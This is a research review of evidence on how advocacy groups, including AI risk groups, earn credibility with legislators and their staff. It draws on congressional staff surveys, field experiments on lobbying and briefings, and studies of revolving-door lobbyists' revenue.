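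Three-quarters of staff in the 2015 survey wanted groups to send policy material ahead of constituent meetings more often, since aides commonly research the subject beforehand and may write the member a memo. A paper that a visitor leaves behind at the meeting arrives too late for that. In 2012, the foundation surveyed 49 House chiefs of staff, and only about a third found most of these papers helpful.

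There is less evidence that admitting the other side's case earns trust. Fitch and colleagues report that staff welcome detailed policy analysis from lobbyists if it isn't biased. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute told Transformer that legislators need a broker who can help them understand "what they're not being told". A group that volunteers the best objection to its own bill helps a little with this. It also spares the aide from first hearing the objection from a company lobbyist or, worse, from her boss.

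None of these surveys has a published result on discretion. The argument for discretion is practical, because an aide who shares an unfinished amendment has to know that it won't appear in a newsletter.

Mass emails can count against an advocacy group. In 2015, 47 percent of staff believed that most campaigns of identical messages went out without constituents' knowledge or approval. An aide who suspects a group of this has reason to doubt its other claims about public support.

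The foundation's most interesting evidence on how long trust takes comes from a program in 2015 and 2016 with Feeding America, a network of food banks, that trained 44 food bank representatives in advocacy. The first group got more than 40 hours of instruction over four months. The foundation then surveyed about 60 of the congressional staffers the trainees met. Ninety percent considered the visitor a trustworthy source of accurate information on issues affecting the food bank, and 97 percent called the visitor very prepared. Only 12 percent of congressional staff called the typical constituent they met very prepared.

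The foundation evaluated its own training and had no comparison group of untrained food bank workers. Its trainees talked about their own work, which few offices would doubt they understood, while an AI risk group asks to be believed on a more disputed subject. Still, staff were willing to call someone trustworthy after a well-prepared meeting, which suggests that credibility doesn't always take years to earn.

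### Where they learn about AI

Policymakers increasingly use AI to inform their views. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reported a survey by Penta, a consultancy, of 2,060 policymakers and senior staff in Congress, the administration and federal agencies. Twenty-seven percent said that AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17 percent a year earlier, which put AI level with experts and web searches. Six in ten used AI at least once a day.

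The *2026 Media Habits Report* (2026) from Avoq, a public affairs firm, puts daily use among Washington policy insiders at 96 percent. The two firms surveyed different groups, and neither figure is for Congress alone. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026) describes lawmakers and aides using the tools to prepare hearing questions and draft amendments.

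An aide who can use a chatbot to check a citation in a minute needs less faith in the person who supplied it, which should help a new group whose facts are right. But she can't use a chatbot to find out whether a forecast about future AI systems will come true. Chatbots are also products of companies that AI risk advocates want Congress to regulate.

Policymakers still rely on traditional sources. Penta's *Reputation, Regulation and Relationships* (2025) describes an earlier survey of about 1,500 policymakers, who relied first on national news, then on research and white papers, then on government sources. On AI, it reports that senior policymakers knew how much they didn't know and wanted a guide. Penta advises companies, many of which would like to be that guide, but the finding fits what other people who deal with Congress describe. A research group could fill the role just as well as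 a company.

### The difference between saying and doing

The low response rates matter because the staffers who don't reply probably differ from those who do. The Legislative Branch Capacity Working Group's *Congressional Capacity Survey* went to 8,485 congressional staff in 2017 and got 441 responses, about 5 percent. Many offices forbid staff to answer surveys. Some of those who replied to Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues said they had made an exception because the study was academic and confidential. The study's respondents looked fairly similar to senior staff in general on party, ideology and other measurable traits, apart from a surplus of Democrats. But staff who make an exception for an academic study may well think more highly of research than their colleagues do.

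Staff may also give the answer that makes them look best. The Congressional Management Foundation asked a group of chiefs of staff whether a person who gives $1,000 to a campaign or one who speaks at a town hall meeting had more influence. One replied, "That depends on who makes the best argument", and the others nodded.

Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues used a list experiment, which lets people admit to something without revealing their individual answers. They showed half the staffers four statements and asked only how many applied to them. The other half saw the same four plus a fifth, that they had developed a new perspective on a policy after speaking with a group that had given money to their boss's campaign. The first half agreed with 2.84 statements on average and the second half with 3.30, so an estimated 45 percent agreed with the fifth.

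The experiment's estimate looks very different from the 2 percent who chose money or a lobbyist's name in 2012, but the comparison is weak because the experiment had only about 100 respondents and the estimate's 95 percent confidence interval runs from zero to nearly everyone. The statement also doesn't establish that the money changed anyone's mind, since a donor can have a good argument. The experiment is a reason to distrust the 2 percent figure, but it doesn't provide a reliable replacement.

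A source can also have influence without being trusted. Beecher Local's *Washington insiders* (2026) describes a survey in which insiders rated social media as more influential than traditional media, though few of them trusted social media. A better test is to randomly vary what legislators hear and record what they do, as field experiments in legislatures have done.

### One messenger or two

Democratic and Republican staff differ widely in how much they rely on some sources. In the 2016 survey, 49 percent of Democratic staffers called information from unions extremely or very important to their advice, compared with 7 percent of Republicans. Fifty-five percent of Democrats and 21 percent of Republicans said the same of information from their own party's leaders.

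The partisan split extends to the use of science. Furnas, LaPira and Wang (2025), in *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy*, analyzed 49,345 congressional committee documents and 191,118 documents from 121 think tanks with a clear ideological leaning. Documents from committees under Democratic control were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite scientific research as those from committees under Republican control. Left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to cite research as right-leaning ones.

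The parties also cite different research. Only 5 to 6 percent of the cited papers appeared in congressional documents from both parties, compared with the 12 to 13 percent expected if party made no difference. Many papers were cited only once, so they couldn't appear in documents from both. Among papers cited at least twice, 31 percent were cited by both parties, compared with an expected 59 percent.

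The gap exists partly because the parties work on different subjects, but it remained when the researchers compared documents with nearly identical titles. One example is a pair of think tank papers on the minimum wage. The Urban Institute, on the left, cited research on who gains and loses income, while the Employment Policies Institute, on the right, cited research almost entirely on jobs. Of the 62 studies cited in total, only one appeared in both papers.

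This is good evidence that the two sides use different research, but weaker evidence about trust. Many of the committee documents are hearing transcripts and witness statements, so their citations partly reflect which witnesses a chair invited. Furnas and colleagues also left out centrist and bipartisan think tanks, which matter most to a group hoping to be heard by both parties. The figures also don't show whether an aide would discount the same briefing if it came from the other side. To test that, a researcher would have to give aides identical text under different letterheads.

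One argument for a single group trusted by both parties is that most major bills need 60 of the 100 senators to get past a filibuster, which usually means support from both parties. Such a group would also offer something scarce. In the foundation's 2023 survey, 96 percent of Democratic staffers and 98 percent of Republican staffers thought that members had to work across party lines to serve the country well, yet none was very satisfied with the current state of bipartisanship.

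AI may also be less partisan than the minimum wage. In a survey reported in HillFaith's *Hill Staff Views*, 57.5 percent of Republican aides and 57 percent of Democratic aides wanted a mix of federal and state AI rules. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft framework of nearly 270 pages for governing advanced AI models.

The case for separate messengers is that people trust their own side more readily, which can be sensible according to the models. Samuel Hammond, whose think tank trains conservative staffers, told Transformer that Congress lacks technical talent "especially on the right". Those staffers may accept an argument from his organization that they would resist from a group they associate with Democrats. Separate messengers can also truthfully stress different points. When Penta asked Republican policymakers in 2025 for the single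 most pressing issue, competition with China came close behind the economy, so a Republican office may want to hear first how a safety rule would affect that competition.

Avoq's *LinkedIn emerges as the only shared platform* (2025) goes further and calls tailoring the message to each political camp essential. Avoq sells help with this kind of messaging. The firm plays down the risk that staffers talk to each other. In 2012, more than a quarter of them named other congressional staff as a valuable source. If a group tells a Republican aide that a bill is mainly about China and a Democratic aide that it is mainly about corporate power, the aides may discover the difference.

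On this evidence, the most promising arrangement is probably to share the technical work and let different people present it. Every office should get the same test result or reading of a bill's text, but it can come from someone the office already has reason to believe. The messengers should disclose any common funder. An aide who later learns that two apparently independent groups worked from the same briefing will count them as one source and wonder why neither told her.

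## Field experiments in legislatures

Lobbyists mostly visit legislators who already agree with them, so comparing the offices they visit with the offices they skip gives little evidence about whether lobbying works. Suppose 70 percent of the legislators a group met last year support its bill, compared with 30 percent of the rest. The meetings may have changed minds, or the group may have met mostly with legislators who already supported the bill. The comparison can also miss a real effect, because a group that meets mainly with doubters and persuades some of them may still find less support among the legislators it met than among the rest.

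Field experiments choose at random which legislators receive a visit, a briefing or an email. With enough legislators, those chosen will resemble the rest in party, ideology and everything else, so a large difference in what they do afterwards is probably an effect of the contact. Most of these experiments also record behavior, such as who attends a meeting or signs a bill, so they don't depend on what staff say persuades them.

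### Who gets the meeting

Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, tested whether political donors get better access. They worked with CREDO Action, a liberal group that in the summer of 2013 wanted House members to cosponsor a bill banning a chemical. In each of 191 districts, the group recruited about a dozen of its own members who had donated to political campaigns, then emailed the representative's scheduler to ask for a half-hour meeting. The emails were the same except that a random third described the visitors as campaign donors and the rest described them as constituents.

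The table shows how often the group met someone at each level or above.

| Most senior person at the meeting | "Constituents" (127 offices) | "Donors" (64 offices) |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Chief of staff or above | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Legislative director, deputy chief of staff or above | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

The percentages for senior people come from few meetings (in the third row, 7 of 127 offices compared with 12 of 64), but chance would produce a gap that large less than one time in a hundred. The difference in the bottom row could easily be due to chance. Nearly half the offices would meet a group of ordinary constituents, usually by sending a legislative assistant or someone from the district office. Calling the visitors donors mainly got them a more senior listener. That result fits poorly with the 2012 survey, in which only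 2 percent of staff chose a donation or a powerful lobbyist's name as what mattered most for access.

The emails didn't say that the visitors had donated to the representative. Offices may have hoped for a future donation, or assumed that donors knew or cared more about the subject, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. It also measured whether visitors got access, not what legislators or staff believed. Only nine representatives cosponsored the bill during the study, in equal proportions in the two groups, and several of their offices had never answered the emails.

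### The same facts from two people

A briefing can change what legislators do, at least when the right person gives it. Zelizer tested this in 2015 in the lower house of an unnamed Southern state (*How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, 2018). Zelizer, then a doctoral student, was an intern for the legislature's veterans' caucus, a bipartisan group of members interested in veterans' issues. Zelizer asked 76 legislators for a private meeting, and all accepted. For each legislator, Zelizer randomly picked four of 16 veterans' bills to explain.

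A one-page handout listed each bill's sponsors, the current law, the problem, the proposed fix and the cost. One bill would have let students take military training courses without using up their scholarships, and the handout listed its cost as more than $200,000 a year. Zelizer told legislators that the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills.

Legislators cosponsored 13.5 percent of the bills they were briefed on and 8.1 percent of the others. After adjustment for how popular each bill was and how readily each legislator signed bills, briefings raised the cosponsorship rate by 5.0 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 8.4. One bill contained a serious drafting error, which the briefing pointed out. The sponsor fixed it before the vote, but legislators who had heard about the error were still about 17 percentage points less likely to vote for the bill. In a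 dissertation, *Legislating while Learning* (2018), Zelizer cautions that this is only one bill, picked out after the fact. Still, the result suggests that legislators responded to the content of the briefings and not just to the attention.

In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) report adding a second messenger the following year. They randomly assigned 29 legislators to a briefing from the same caucus staffer, 24 to one from a citizen advocate, and 28 to no briefing. Both messengers gave the same information about four bills chosen at random from 16. The advocate was a disabled veteran who had interned for a state senator, still attended caucus meetings, and interviewed legislators on his own public access television show. He met 22 of his 24 legislators, and the staffer met 25 of 29.

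Legislators cosponsored 16.3 percent of the bills nobody briefed them on, 13.5 percent of those the advocate explained, and 26.7 percent of those the staffer explained. On these raw figures, the staffer raised cosponsorship by about ten percentage points, while the advocate, presenting the same facts, did not raise it.

Much of the ten points came from bad luck in the draw. Two of the 16 bills were popular with legislators who had no briefing, and the staffer happened to get them unusually often. Made-up figures show how this distorts the comparison. Suppose 60 percent of legislators would sign either popular bill and 10 percent would sign any of the others, whatever anyone told them. If the popular bills make up an eighth of the unbriefed cases, average support there is about 16 percent:

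(0.125 × 60) + (0.875 × 10) = 16.25

If they make up a quarter of the staffer's cases, average support there is 22.5 percent, although the staffer has persuaded nobody:

(0.25 × 60) + (0.75 × 10) = 22.5

The researchers therefore used a regression that in effect compares briefed and unbriefed legislators on the same bill. This reduces the staffer's estimated effect to 4.0 points (standard error 3.1), with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −2 to 10. The advocate's estimated effect is −1.2 points, with an interval from about −5 to 3. The difference between the two effects is about 5 points, and combining their standard errors gives an interval of roughly −2 to 13. Camp and colleagues conclude that the information influenced legislators when it came from the staffer, but this experiment alone can't rule out that the messenger made no difference.

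With the 2015 results included, the staffer's average effect over the two years is about 5 points, with more weight on the more precise estimate. The gap between the staffer and the advocate is then about 6 points, with an interval of roughly 1 to 11. This comparison is less well controlled, because the bills changed between the years and the advocate took part in only one year.

The experiment also compared only one staffer with one advocate, and the two differed in much more than their jobs. The staffer in both years was Zelizer, who also helped design and analyze the studies. Researchers would need to test many staffers and many advocates to learn whether legislators trust staffers more.

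If the gap is real, it bears on how long it takes to build credibility. The intern was new to the building, while the advocate already had strong relationships in the legislature, so the intern's role with a bipartisan caucus would have counted for more than the advocate's connections. Funders who place fellows in congressional offices hope for roughly the same effect.

### Emails from established lobbyists

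Camp and colleagues ran their other three experiments in a Northern state with a full-time, professional legislature. A lobbyist employed by a private college carried out two of them, and the president of a trade association for colleges and universities carried out the third. Both were often in touch with legislators.

The college lobbyist wanted money for graduate student aid and campus construction, and asked nearly every legislator to post support for both on Twitter. The researchers randomly chose one of the two programs for each legislator, and he sent that legislator a one-page research report on it. One report said when the state had set up its construction grants, that only half of the previous year's applications had received money, and that the program had helped create 10,000 jobs. In the second year he sent the report by post as well as email. The trade association's president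 emailed economic forecasts and a request for a tweet to a random half of legislators, and nothing to the rest.

| Date | Sender | Tweets of support without the report or email | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | College lobbyist | 6 of 210 (2.9%) | 3 of 210 (1.4%) |
| January 2017 | College lobbyist | 7 of 206 (3.4%) | 5 of 206 (2.4%) |
| March 2018 | Trade association president | 0 of 100 | 0 of 96 |

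The reports clearly didn't produce widespread public support, but 21 tweets in three years are too few to say much more. The college lobbyist asked everyone to tweet, so his experiments tested what a research report adds to a request, not whether the request itself has any effect. Even the result of zero out of 96 is compatible with a true response rate of up to about 3 percent.

Tweets may also be the wrong outcome to measure. One legislator wrote back, "I am on board and talking to our Higher Ed Chair." A lobbyist would probably value that conversation more than a tweet, but the results don't include it. The emails also went out when the proposals were largely settled, and lobbyists may have more influence earlier, during drafting.

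These results are some evidence against the view that relationships make a lobbyist's information persuasive. All three lobbyists in the four experiments already had the relationships that a new AI risk group hopes to build, but their information had no detectable effect. However, the experiments didn't compare them with an unknown lobbyist, who might have done even worse. The experiments also left out some of the people with whom relationships probably matter most. The researchers excluded a handful of party leaders because the college lobbyist needed to contact them regardless of random assignment, and the 2018 experiment also excluded holders of key committee posts.

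The college lobbyist's two experiments come closest to testing repeated contact, because 180 legislators were in office for both. There were second-year tweets in 2 of the 85 cases where he sent no report on a program in either year, 6 of the 190 where he sent one in a single year, and 1 of the 85 where he sent one in both years. Camp and colleagues see no sign that repetition helped, but with only nine tweets in all, even a doubling of support could have gone unnoticed.

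### Over a meal

Lobbyists may also win more support when they meet legislators outside the office. Grose, Lopez and colleagues (2022), in *Social Lobbying*, worked with a lobbying firm that randomly divided the members of the California legislature into three groups. The firm asked one group for a meeting in their offices, invited another to a local restaurant, and left the third alone. At both kinds of meeting, the lobbyist asked the legislator or an aide to support a state policy and post that support on social media.

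*When lobbyists and legislators socialize, lobbyists are more likely to get what they want*, the researchers' article in Good Authority, reports that legislators whom the firm lobbied socially were more than 25 percentage points more likely to support the policy publicly than those in either of the other groups. Camp and colleagues put the gain from the same study at 12 points. The larger figure may count only the people who came to the restaurant, and the smaller one everyone the firm was supposed to invite, but neither account explains the difference. Both report that the office meetings had no clear effect.

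The researchers suggest that people in a restaurant have fewer interruptions, more time and a better mood, and that giving up office time to meet is a sign that both sides are committed to the discussion. Meals could work for these reasons without making the legislator trust the lobbyist more. After an enjoyable dinner, an aide may send a harmless tweet as a courtesy and still check every figure in the lobbyist's next memo. The meals worked least well on legislators whose views were far from the interest group's.

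An experiment with one firm in one state is weak evidence for a gain this large, and one of the researchers, Pamela Lopez, is a partner in a lobbying firm. The method would also be hard to copy in Washington, because House and Senate gift rules generally stop registered lobbyists from buying meals for members or aides, although they can meet for coffee if each person pays for their own.

The effect of a phone call seems to depend on who is calling. Camp and colleagues summarize a 2020 experiment by Yan in which a call from an interest group's employee did not make state legislators more likely to support the group's bill. There was some evidence that calls from constituents did.

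### Information that legislators can use

Legislators respond more clearly to information about their own voters. For *Can learning constituency opinion affect how legislators vote?*, Butler and Nickerson (2011) surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about spending proposals that the governor had put to a special session in the summer of 2008. They gave a randomly chosen half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote the way their constituents wanted.

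This experiment recorded actual votes, which have greater consequences for a legislator than a tweet does. Its result is also consistent with the finding that congressional staff often misjudge what voters want. A new AI risk group could use a district poll soon after it is founded, though the poll would be just as useful to the group's opponents if voters sided with them.

Researchers have also tested whether academics can become useful to Congress quickly. Max Crowley, Taylor Scott and their colleagues run the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, which asks congressional offices what they are working on and introduces them to researchers who study it. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* (2024) describes a pilot in which ten offices made 79 requests for briefs, speakers, analysis and similar help on children and young people.

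In the full trial, Crowley and Scott randomly assigned 96 congressional offices to receive this help or go without it, as they recount in *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together* in Issues in Science and Technology. Offices that received it said they valued research more for understanding issues, and they used more research in the legislation they introduced. However, the team was evaluating its own program on child and family policy, where few companies stood to lose from the findings. A bill that cites more research may also reach the same conclusion it would have reached without it. Even so, the trial suggests that offices will use experts they have just met if those experts answer a question the office is already asking.

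The same team then tested email in *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* (Scott, Collier and colleagues, 2023). They randomly assigned three-quarters of about 4,000 state legislators on health committees to receive up to 75 short emails linking to fact sheets over 13 months, starting in March 2020. Each email came from the researcher who had written the fact sheet, covered a subject policy staff had been asking about, and offered to answer questions. On average, each mailing led to about two real exchanges, such as a request for a meeting.

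Legislators who received the emails wrote 24 percent more social media posts about COVID-19 that used research language, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4 to 48 percent. The increase was small in absolute terms, from about 1.4 to 1.6 posts per legislator over 16 months. The researchers counted phrases such as "data shows" and did not check whether the posts were accurate.

The two sets of experiments don't show that legislators act on emails from academics and ignore emails from lobbyists. The college lobbyist's emails could have worked as well as the academics' did without anyone being able to tell, because a 24 percent increase on his starting rate of 2.9 percent would be only 0.7 percentage points, half the standard error of his 2016 experiment. The academics also asked for less, since a legislator can mention a study without backing anybody's budget request.

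### From one legislator to the next

A group doesn't have to brief everyone itself if legislators pass on what they hear. In the Southern state, many legislators shared an office suite, so some who weren't briefed on a bill worked beside a colleague who was. Zelizer (2019), in *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow*, argues that officemates' positions are linked. Using two years of data, the dissertation estimates that having a briefed officemate was nearly 80 percent as effective as a direct briefing. The effect appeared only for bills that reached the floor, where legislators had to vote and so had a reason to ask.

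Members choose their officemates in that state, often friends from neighboring districts. In Congress, offices in the same corridor may have much less to do with each other. Zelizer notes that a study of Congress's office lottery found no important influence between neighbors. A reanalysis of the New Mexico experiment looked for influence between legislators with similar views and also found none.

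Colleagues can also carry information across party lines. In another of Zelizer's experiments, a bipartisan caucus of first-term members discussed randomly chosen bills at its meetings. Support for those bills rose, and cosponsorship rose most among members who were not in the sponsor's party. Before a discussion, legislators were less likely to back a bill from the other party, even when its sponsor's general views were close to their own. Discussing the bill nearly removed this difference, perhaps because they had been unsure what the other party's bill did.

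### Messenger, setting and information

Only the Southern experiment changed the messenger while keeping the facts the same, and only the California experiment changed the setting while keeping the request the same. The evidence that the messenger or the setting matters therefore comes from a handful of people. The evidence that information matters is broader and comes from briefings, polls and fact sheets in several legislatures. It suggests that information works mainly when legislators already have some use for it.

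Zelizer's 2015 briefings had almost no effect on legislators who rarely signed the sponsor's other bills. Among those with an average record of signing them, the cosponsorship rate was 10.7 percent with a briefing and 5.1 percent without. The models of cheap talk and of helping allies would predict this, and the California meals showed a similar pattern. For an AI risk group, a good briefing will probably turn a sympathetic legislator into an active one more often than it converts an opponent.

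Legislators also had almost no other source for the information in the briefings. The Southern state had 579 registered lobbyists, none of whom represented veterans, and it had abolished its joint committee on veterans' affairs a few years earlier. Few people want to be seen opposing veterans, too. An aide working on AI in 2026 hears from well-funded companies and several rival advocacy groups, so one more briefing may well have less effect on her than the 5 points found in that state.

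### An experiment on slow trust

None of these researchers randomly varied how long a group had known an office, so none directly tested whether credibility takes years to build. The college lobbyist contacted the same legislators two years in a row, but he already knew many of them. Scott and colleagues sent emails for over a year, but the emails came from many different researchers, and the published results don't compare the early months with the later ones.

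A direct test would need a new group and a set of offices that had never heard of it. The researchers would randomly assign each office to one of three schedules:

- eight short briefings spread over two years;
- the same eight briefings packed into the last two months;
- no contact until the final week.

In the final week, every office would get the same request, for instance to ask a hearing witness a particular question. The request would depend on a true claim and include a link to the evidence. The researchers would record whether the office asked the question and whether anyone there had opened the link. They would need both records because an aide who acts after reading the evidence may trust the evidence but not the sender.

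If the offices on the two-year schedule acted on the group's word more often than those on the two-month schedule, time itself would matter. If the two schedules worked equally well and both worked better than no earlier contact, the number of useful contacts would matter more than the years, as the counting example in the models suggests, and a newcomer with enough staff could build trust within a single Congress. If all three sets of offices acted on the group's word equally often, past contact would add little, at least for a small request like this one.

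Sample size is the main difficulty. If 10 percent of offices would act on a stranger's word and 25 percent on that of a group they had known for two years, a study would need about 100 offices on each schedule to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Congress, with 535 members, has enough offices for that. But if the two-month schedule produced 20 percent, distinguishing that from 25 percent would take about 1,100 offices on each schedule. A study that large would have to span many state legislatures, where Scott and colleagues have shown that researchers can reach thousands of members.

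Many aides would leave over the two years. The researchers should keep those offices in the analysis, because the aides who stay may differ from those who leave, and because an advocacy group would lose the same contacts in practice. The researchers would also have to watch for aides in offices on different schedules sharing information with each other. Finding a willing group could be even harder, because people who think AI may soon cause a catastrophe will not want to ignore a third of their offices for two years.

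In a cheaper experiment, the group could randomly choose half of the offices it already briefs and, every few months, send them a short list of its earlier predictions and how each had turned out, including the wrong ones. If those offices became more willing than the others to act on what the group told them, it would know that a track record helps more when someone points it out, and that it need not wait for busy aides to notice.

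## What lobbying records show about hired connections

A group that doesn't want to spend years getting to know congressional offices can hire someone who already knows them. LegiStorm (2026), a company that tracks congressional staff, reported that 755 former congressional employees registered as lobbyists in 2025, over 45 percent more than in 2024. They included 395 Republicans and 343 Democrats. In the same post, LegiStorm counted only 431 newly registered lobbyists that year and didn't explain the gap. The larger number may include former aides who had lobbied before and registered again with a new employer.

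US law makes public much of what clients pay for lobbying, so researchers can estimate how much a former aide's connections are worth to a lobbying firm. It is harder to tell whether clients are paying for credibility.

### What the forms contain

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, people must register as lobbyists if a client pays them, they contact officials more than once, and lobbying, including preparing for meetings, takes up at least 20 percent of the time they spend on that client. Lobbying firms and organizations that employ their own lobbyists then file a report every quarter.

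One *Lobbying Report* (2026) covers AI infrastructure, government purchasing of AI and export controls. It names four lobbyists and lists their former government posts, which filers must disclose. One had been deputy staff director for the majority on the House Energy and Commerce Committee until 2025, and another had been a chief counsel on the Senate Judiciary Committee. Filers must also report the firm's income from the client and which houses of Congress and agencies the firm lobbied. They don't have to report which legislators or aides the lobbyists met, or what the lobbyists said.

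Researchers can match these names to staff careers because the House and Senate publish their payrolls. LegiStorm has compiled the payrolls from 2000 onward into a database of each aide's offices, job titles, dates and pay. LegiStorm also compares former aides' names with those of newly registered lobbyists and checks the matches against online biographies. *Shadow Lobbyists* (d'Este, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2023) combined this database with the lobbying reports to follow former officials into lobbying firms.

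The dollar figures are rough. If a firm reports $40,000 from a client and names four lobbyists, a researcher might credit each with $10,000, though one may have done nearly all the work. ProPublica, a news organization that publishes a searchable version of the filings, notes that firms round their income to the nearest $10,000 and don't have to disclose very small amounts. Some organizations also include spending that doesn't belong in the reports, such as lobbying of state governments.

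### Ties to former colleagues

*Cashing In On Connections* measures a former aide's connections by counting the people who had ever shared a congressional office with the aide and still worked in Congress during the aide's first year as a lobbyist. In this early version of McCrain's study, the average was 70. Going from 70 connections to 128 predicted $155,000 more in lobbying revenue that year, or about $2,700 for each additional former colleague. For lobbyists with certain backgrounds, the predicted gain was $360,000.

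*Revolving Door Lobbyists and the Value of Congressional Staff Connections* (McCrain, 2018) compares former aides who had many former colleagues still in Congress with those who had fewer, after allowing for differences such as job title and experience in each chamber. It concludes that ties to former coworkers are the main reason these lobbyists are worth more. All of them worked for lobbying firms, so the results may not apply to lobbyists who work directly for a company or charity.

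The main threat to this conclusion is that well-connected aides may differ from others in ways payroll records don't show. A talented aide may get job offers from several offices, which give her more former colleagues and teach her how to get an amendment through a committee. Her clients might be paying for that skill rather than for her connections. *Exit Strategy*, a study of congressional staffers, gives some reason to worry about this. It found that members of Congress who employed future lobbyists were more productive legislators, especially in those staffers' final terms. The staffers may have been unusually able, or they may have been showing off their skills to future employers.

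Researchers can also try to separate contacts from expertise by looking at what lobbyists do when a legislator changes committees. Suppose a senator moves from a health committee to a technology committee. A lobbyist who sells knowledge of health policy should keep working on health, while one who sells a relationship with the senator should start taking technology clients. Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014) studied whether lobbyists' value comes from whom they know or what they know and, according to *From the Halls of Congress to K Street*, argue that connections bring a larger revenue premium than expertise on an issue.

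However, a lobbyist who follows a senator to a new subject may be relying on something other than trust. She may know how the senator likes to receive information, or be good at drafting for that office. A newcomer might learn some of this from a former aide without the aide calling the office on its behalf.

### When the contacts leave

If clients pay for connections, former insiders should lose value as the people they know leave. Strickland (2023), in *The contingent value of connections*, tested this with former state legislators. Because few states publish what lobbyists earn, Strickland counted their clients. The data came from lists of legislators and registered lobbyists at five points between about 1949 and 2009, although some states had no lists for the earlier years.

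Strickland compared former legislators with other lobbyists in the same state and looked at how the gap in their client numbers changed with turnover. For each additional percentage point of members replaced every two years, former legislators' lead shrank by about 0.09 clients. Turnover fell by 40 points or more in some states over the period, and a 40-point fall would predict a lead 3.6 clients larger. Leaving out three observations from states where the records may credit lobbyists with all of their firm's clients cut the estimate to 0.04 clients per point, or 1.6 clients for a 40-point fall.

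Strickland compares each state with itself over time, so permanent differences between states can't explain the result. But legislatures with falling turnover were often also becoming more professional, with better pay and more staff, and changes like these could have raised the demand for former members. The number of clients is also an imperfect measure of value, because one large company may pay more than ten small associations.

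In data on individual lobbyists, legislative turnover was associated with fewer clients for former legislators but not for other lobbyists. An election may therefore do less damage to a new group with no former legislators lobbying for it than to an established group that relies on them. The effect of turnover was stronger in states with more legislative staff. Strickland suggests that groups in those states can hire former aides instead of former legislators, and there are many former congressional aides.

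Connections can also lose value when power moves to another branch of government. In *K Street Shifts AI Lobbying to Where the Power Is Going—Congress* (2026), Bloomberg Government reported that AI lobbyists who had spent more than a year focusing on the White House expected to turn more to lawmakers. A lobbyist hired for her friends in the administration would be less useful after such a shift.

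Since 2007, federal law has made former members and senior aides wait one to two years before they can lobby. Some of their contacts will leave Congress in the meantime. A former aide can still advise a client during the wait, which is useful to a group that needs to understand Congress more than it needs introductions.

### Former officials who don't register

The 20 percent threshold lets a former official work at a lobbying firm, and even do some lobbying, without appearing on the firm's reports. Nobody independently checks how people count their time. The Government Accountability Office audits the reports firms file, but it isn't required to look for people who should have registered and didn't.

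A well-known example is Tom Daschle, the former Democratic leader in the Senate, who became a policy adviser at the law firm Alston & Bird. D'Este and colleagues recount that the firm's lobbying revenue rose from $2.6 million in 2004, the year Daschle arrived, to $6.6 million the next year. He did not register as a lobbyist until 2016.

To find out whether such cases were typical, the researchers followed 129 firms with an average of at least ten registered lobbyists between 1998 and 2012. They identified 43 former aides and members of Congress who worked at 28 of these firms without registering as lobbyists. They compared each firm's revenue when it employed such people with its revenue when it didn't, using the other firms to account for changes across the industry and adjusting for the number of registered lobbyists.

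One additional unregistered former official at a firm was associated with about 20 percent more revenue. The estimate fell to 16 percent when the researchers allowed each firm its own growth trend, and to about 11 percent when they looked only at one-year changes. The table shows approximate results for each kind of employee separately.

| One additional employee | Change in lobbying revenue | 95% confidence interval |
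|---|---|---|
| Unregistered former aide | 17% | 3 to 31% |
| Registered former aide | 9% | 6 to 12% |
| Unregistered former member of Congress | 18% | −3 to 38% |
| Registered former member of Congress | 17% | 8 to 25% |
| Other registered lobbyist | 6% | 5 to 7% |

The estimates for unregistered people are imprecise, and the difference between registered and unregistered aides could easily be due to chance. A registered former aide brought in only about 3 percentage points more than a lobbyist with no congressional background. Former members seem to have brought in considerably more.

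The main problem with this inference is that a firm may hire a former official because it has just won new business. Revenue would then rise when the official arrived even if he or she had nothing to do with it. d'Este and colleagues checked for this in 26 cases where a firm took on its first unregistered official. Revenue was fairly flat over the two years before the hire and jumped on arrival, so the firms weren't just hiring in the middle of a boom. But a firm could still have signed a large client and hired the official to serve that client in the same six months.

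The researchers also tested whether adding any other employees would have had the same effect. They drew random samples from 4,969 unregistered employees who had never worked in Congress and found no reliable gain in revenue from a comparable number of them. This is decent evidence that congressional experience matters, but it doesn't show which part of that experience does. A former senator may persuade old colleagues, advise registered lobbyists on whom to approach, or attract clients who like having a former senator on the team.

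The study also gives AI risk groups a reason to read lobbying records with caution. A company with four registered lobbyists working on an AI bill may also be getting advice from other former officials whom the reports don't name.

### What clients may be paying for

A client who pays more for a connected lobbyist presumably expects something in return, but that may be access rather than credibility. An aide may agree to see a former colleague out of friendship and still check every claim. *Exit Strategy* reports that legislators whose aides later became lobbyists gave lobbying firms more access, which might mean only that the aides were thinking about their next job. The CREDO experiment found that describing visitors as donors got them meetings with more senior people, but it provided no evidence that those people believed them more.

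Clients also pay for information about Congress. In a 2026 news report on Mehlman Consulting's website, the lobbyist Hoefer said that much of the AI work consists of companies "trying to understand what's coming and make sure they're not blindsided". A lobbyist can inform clients well even if nobody in Congress trusts what they say about policy, because they only need to know which chair is drafting a bill and when amendments are due.

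Some of the fee may buy reassurance. When a bill threatens a company, an executive who has hired three former chiefs of staff can tell the board that the company did everything possible. Clients may also struggle to judge what they are getting. Strickland cites Lee Drutman's argument that clients know less than their lobbyists about the lobbyists' connections. Strickland thinks clients can judge those connections at least roughly, and the loss of clients where turnover was high supports that view. But a client who noticed that a lobbyist's friends had left might still not know whether those friends had ever acted on the lobbyist's advice.

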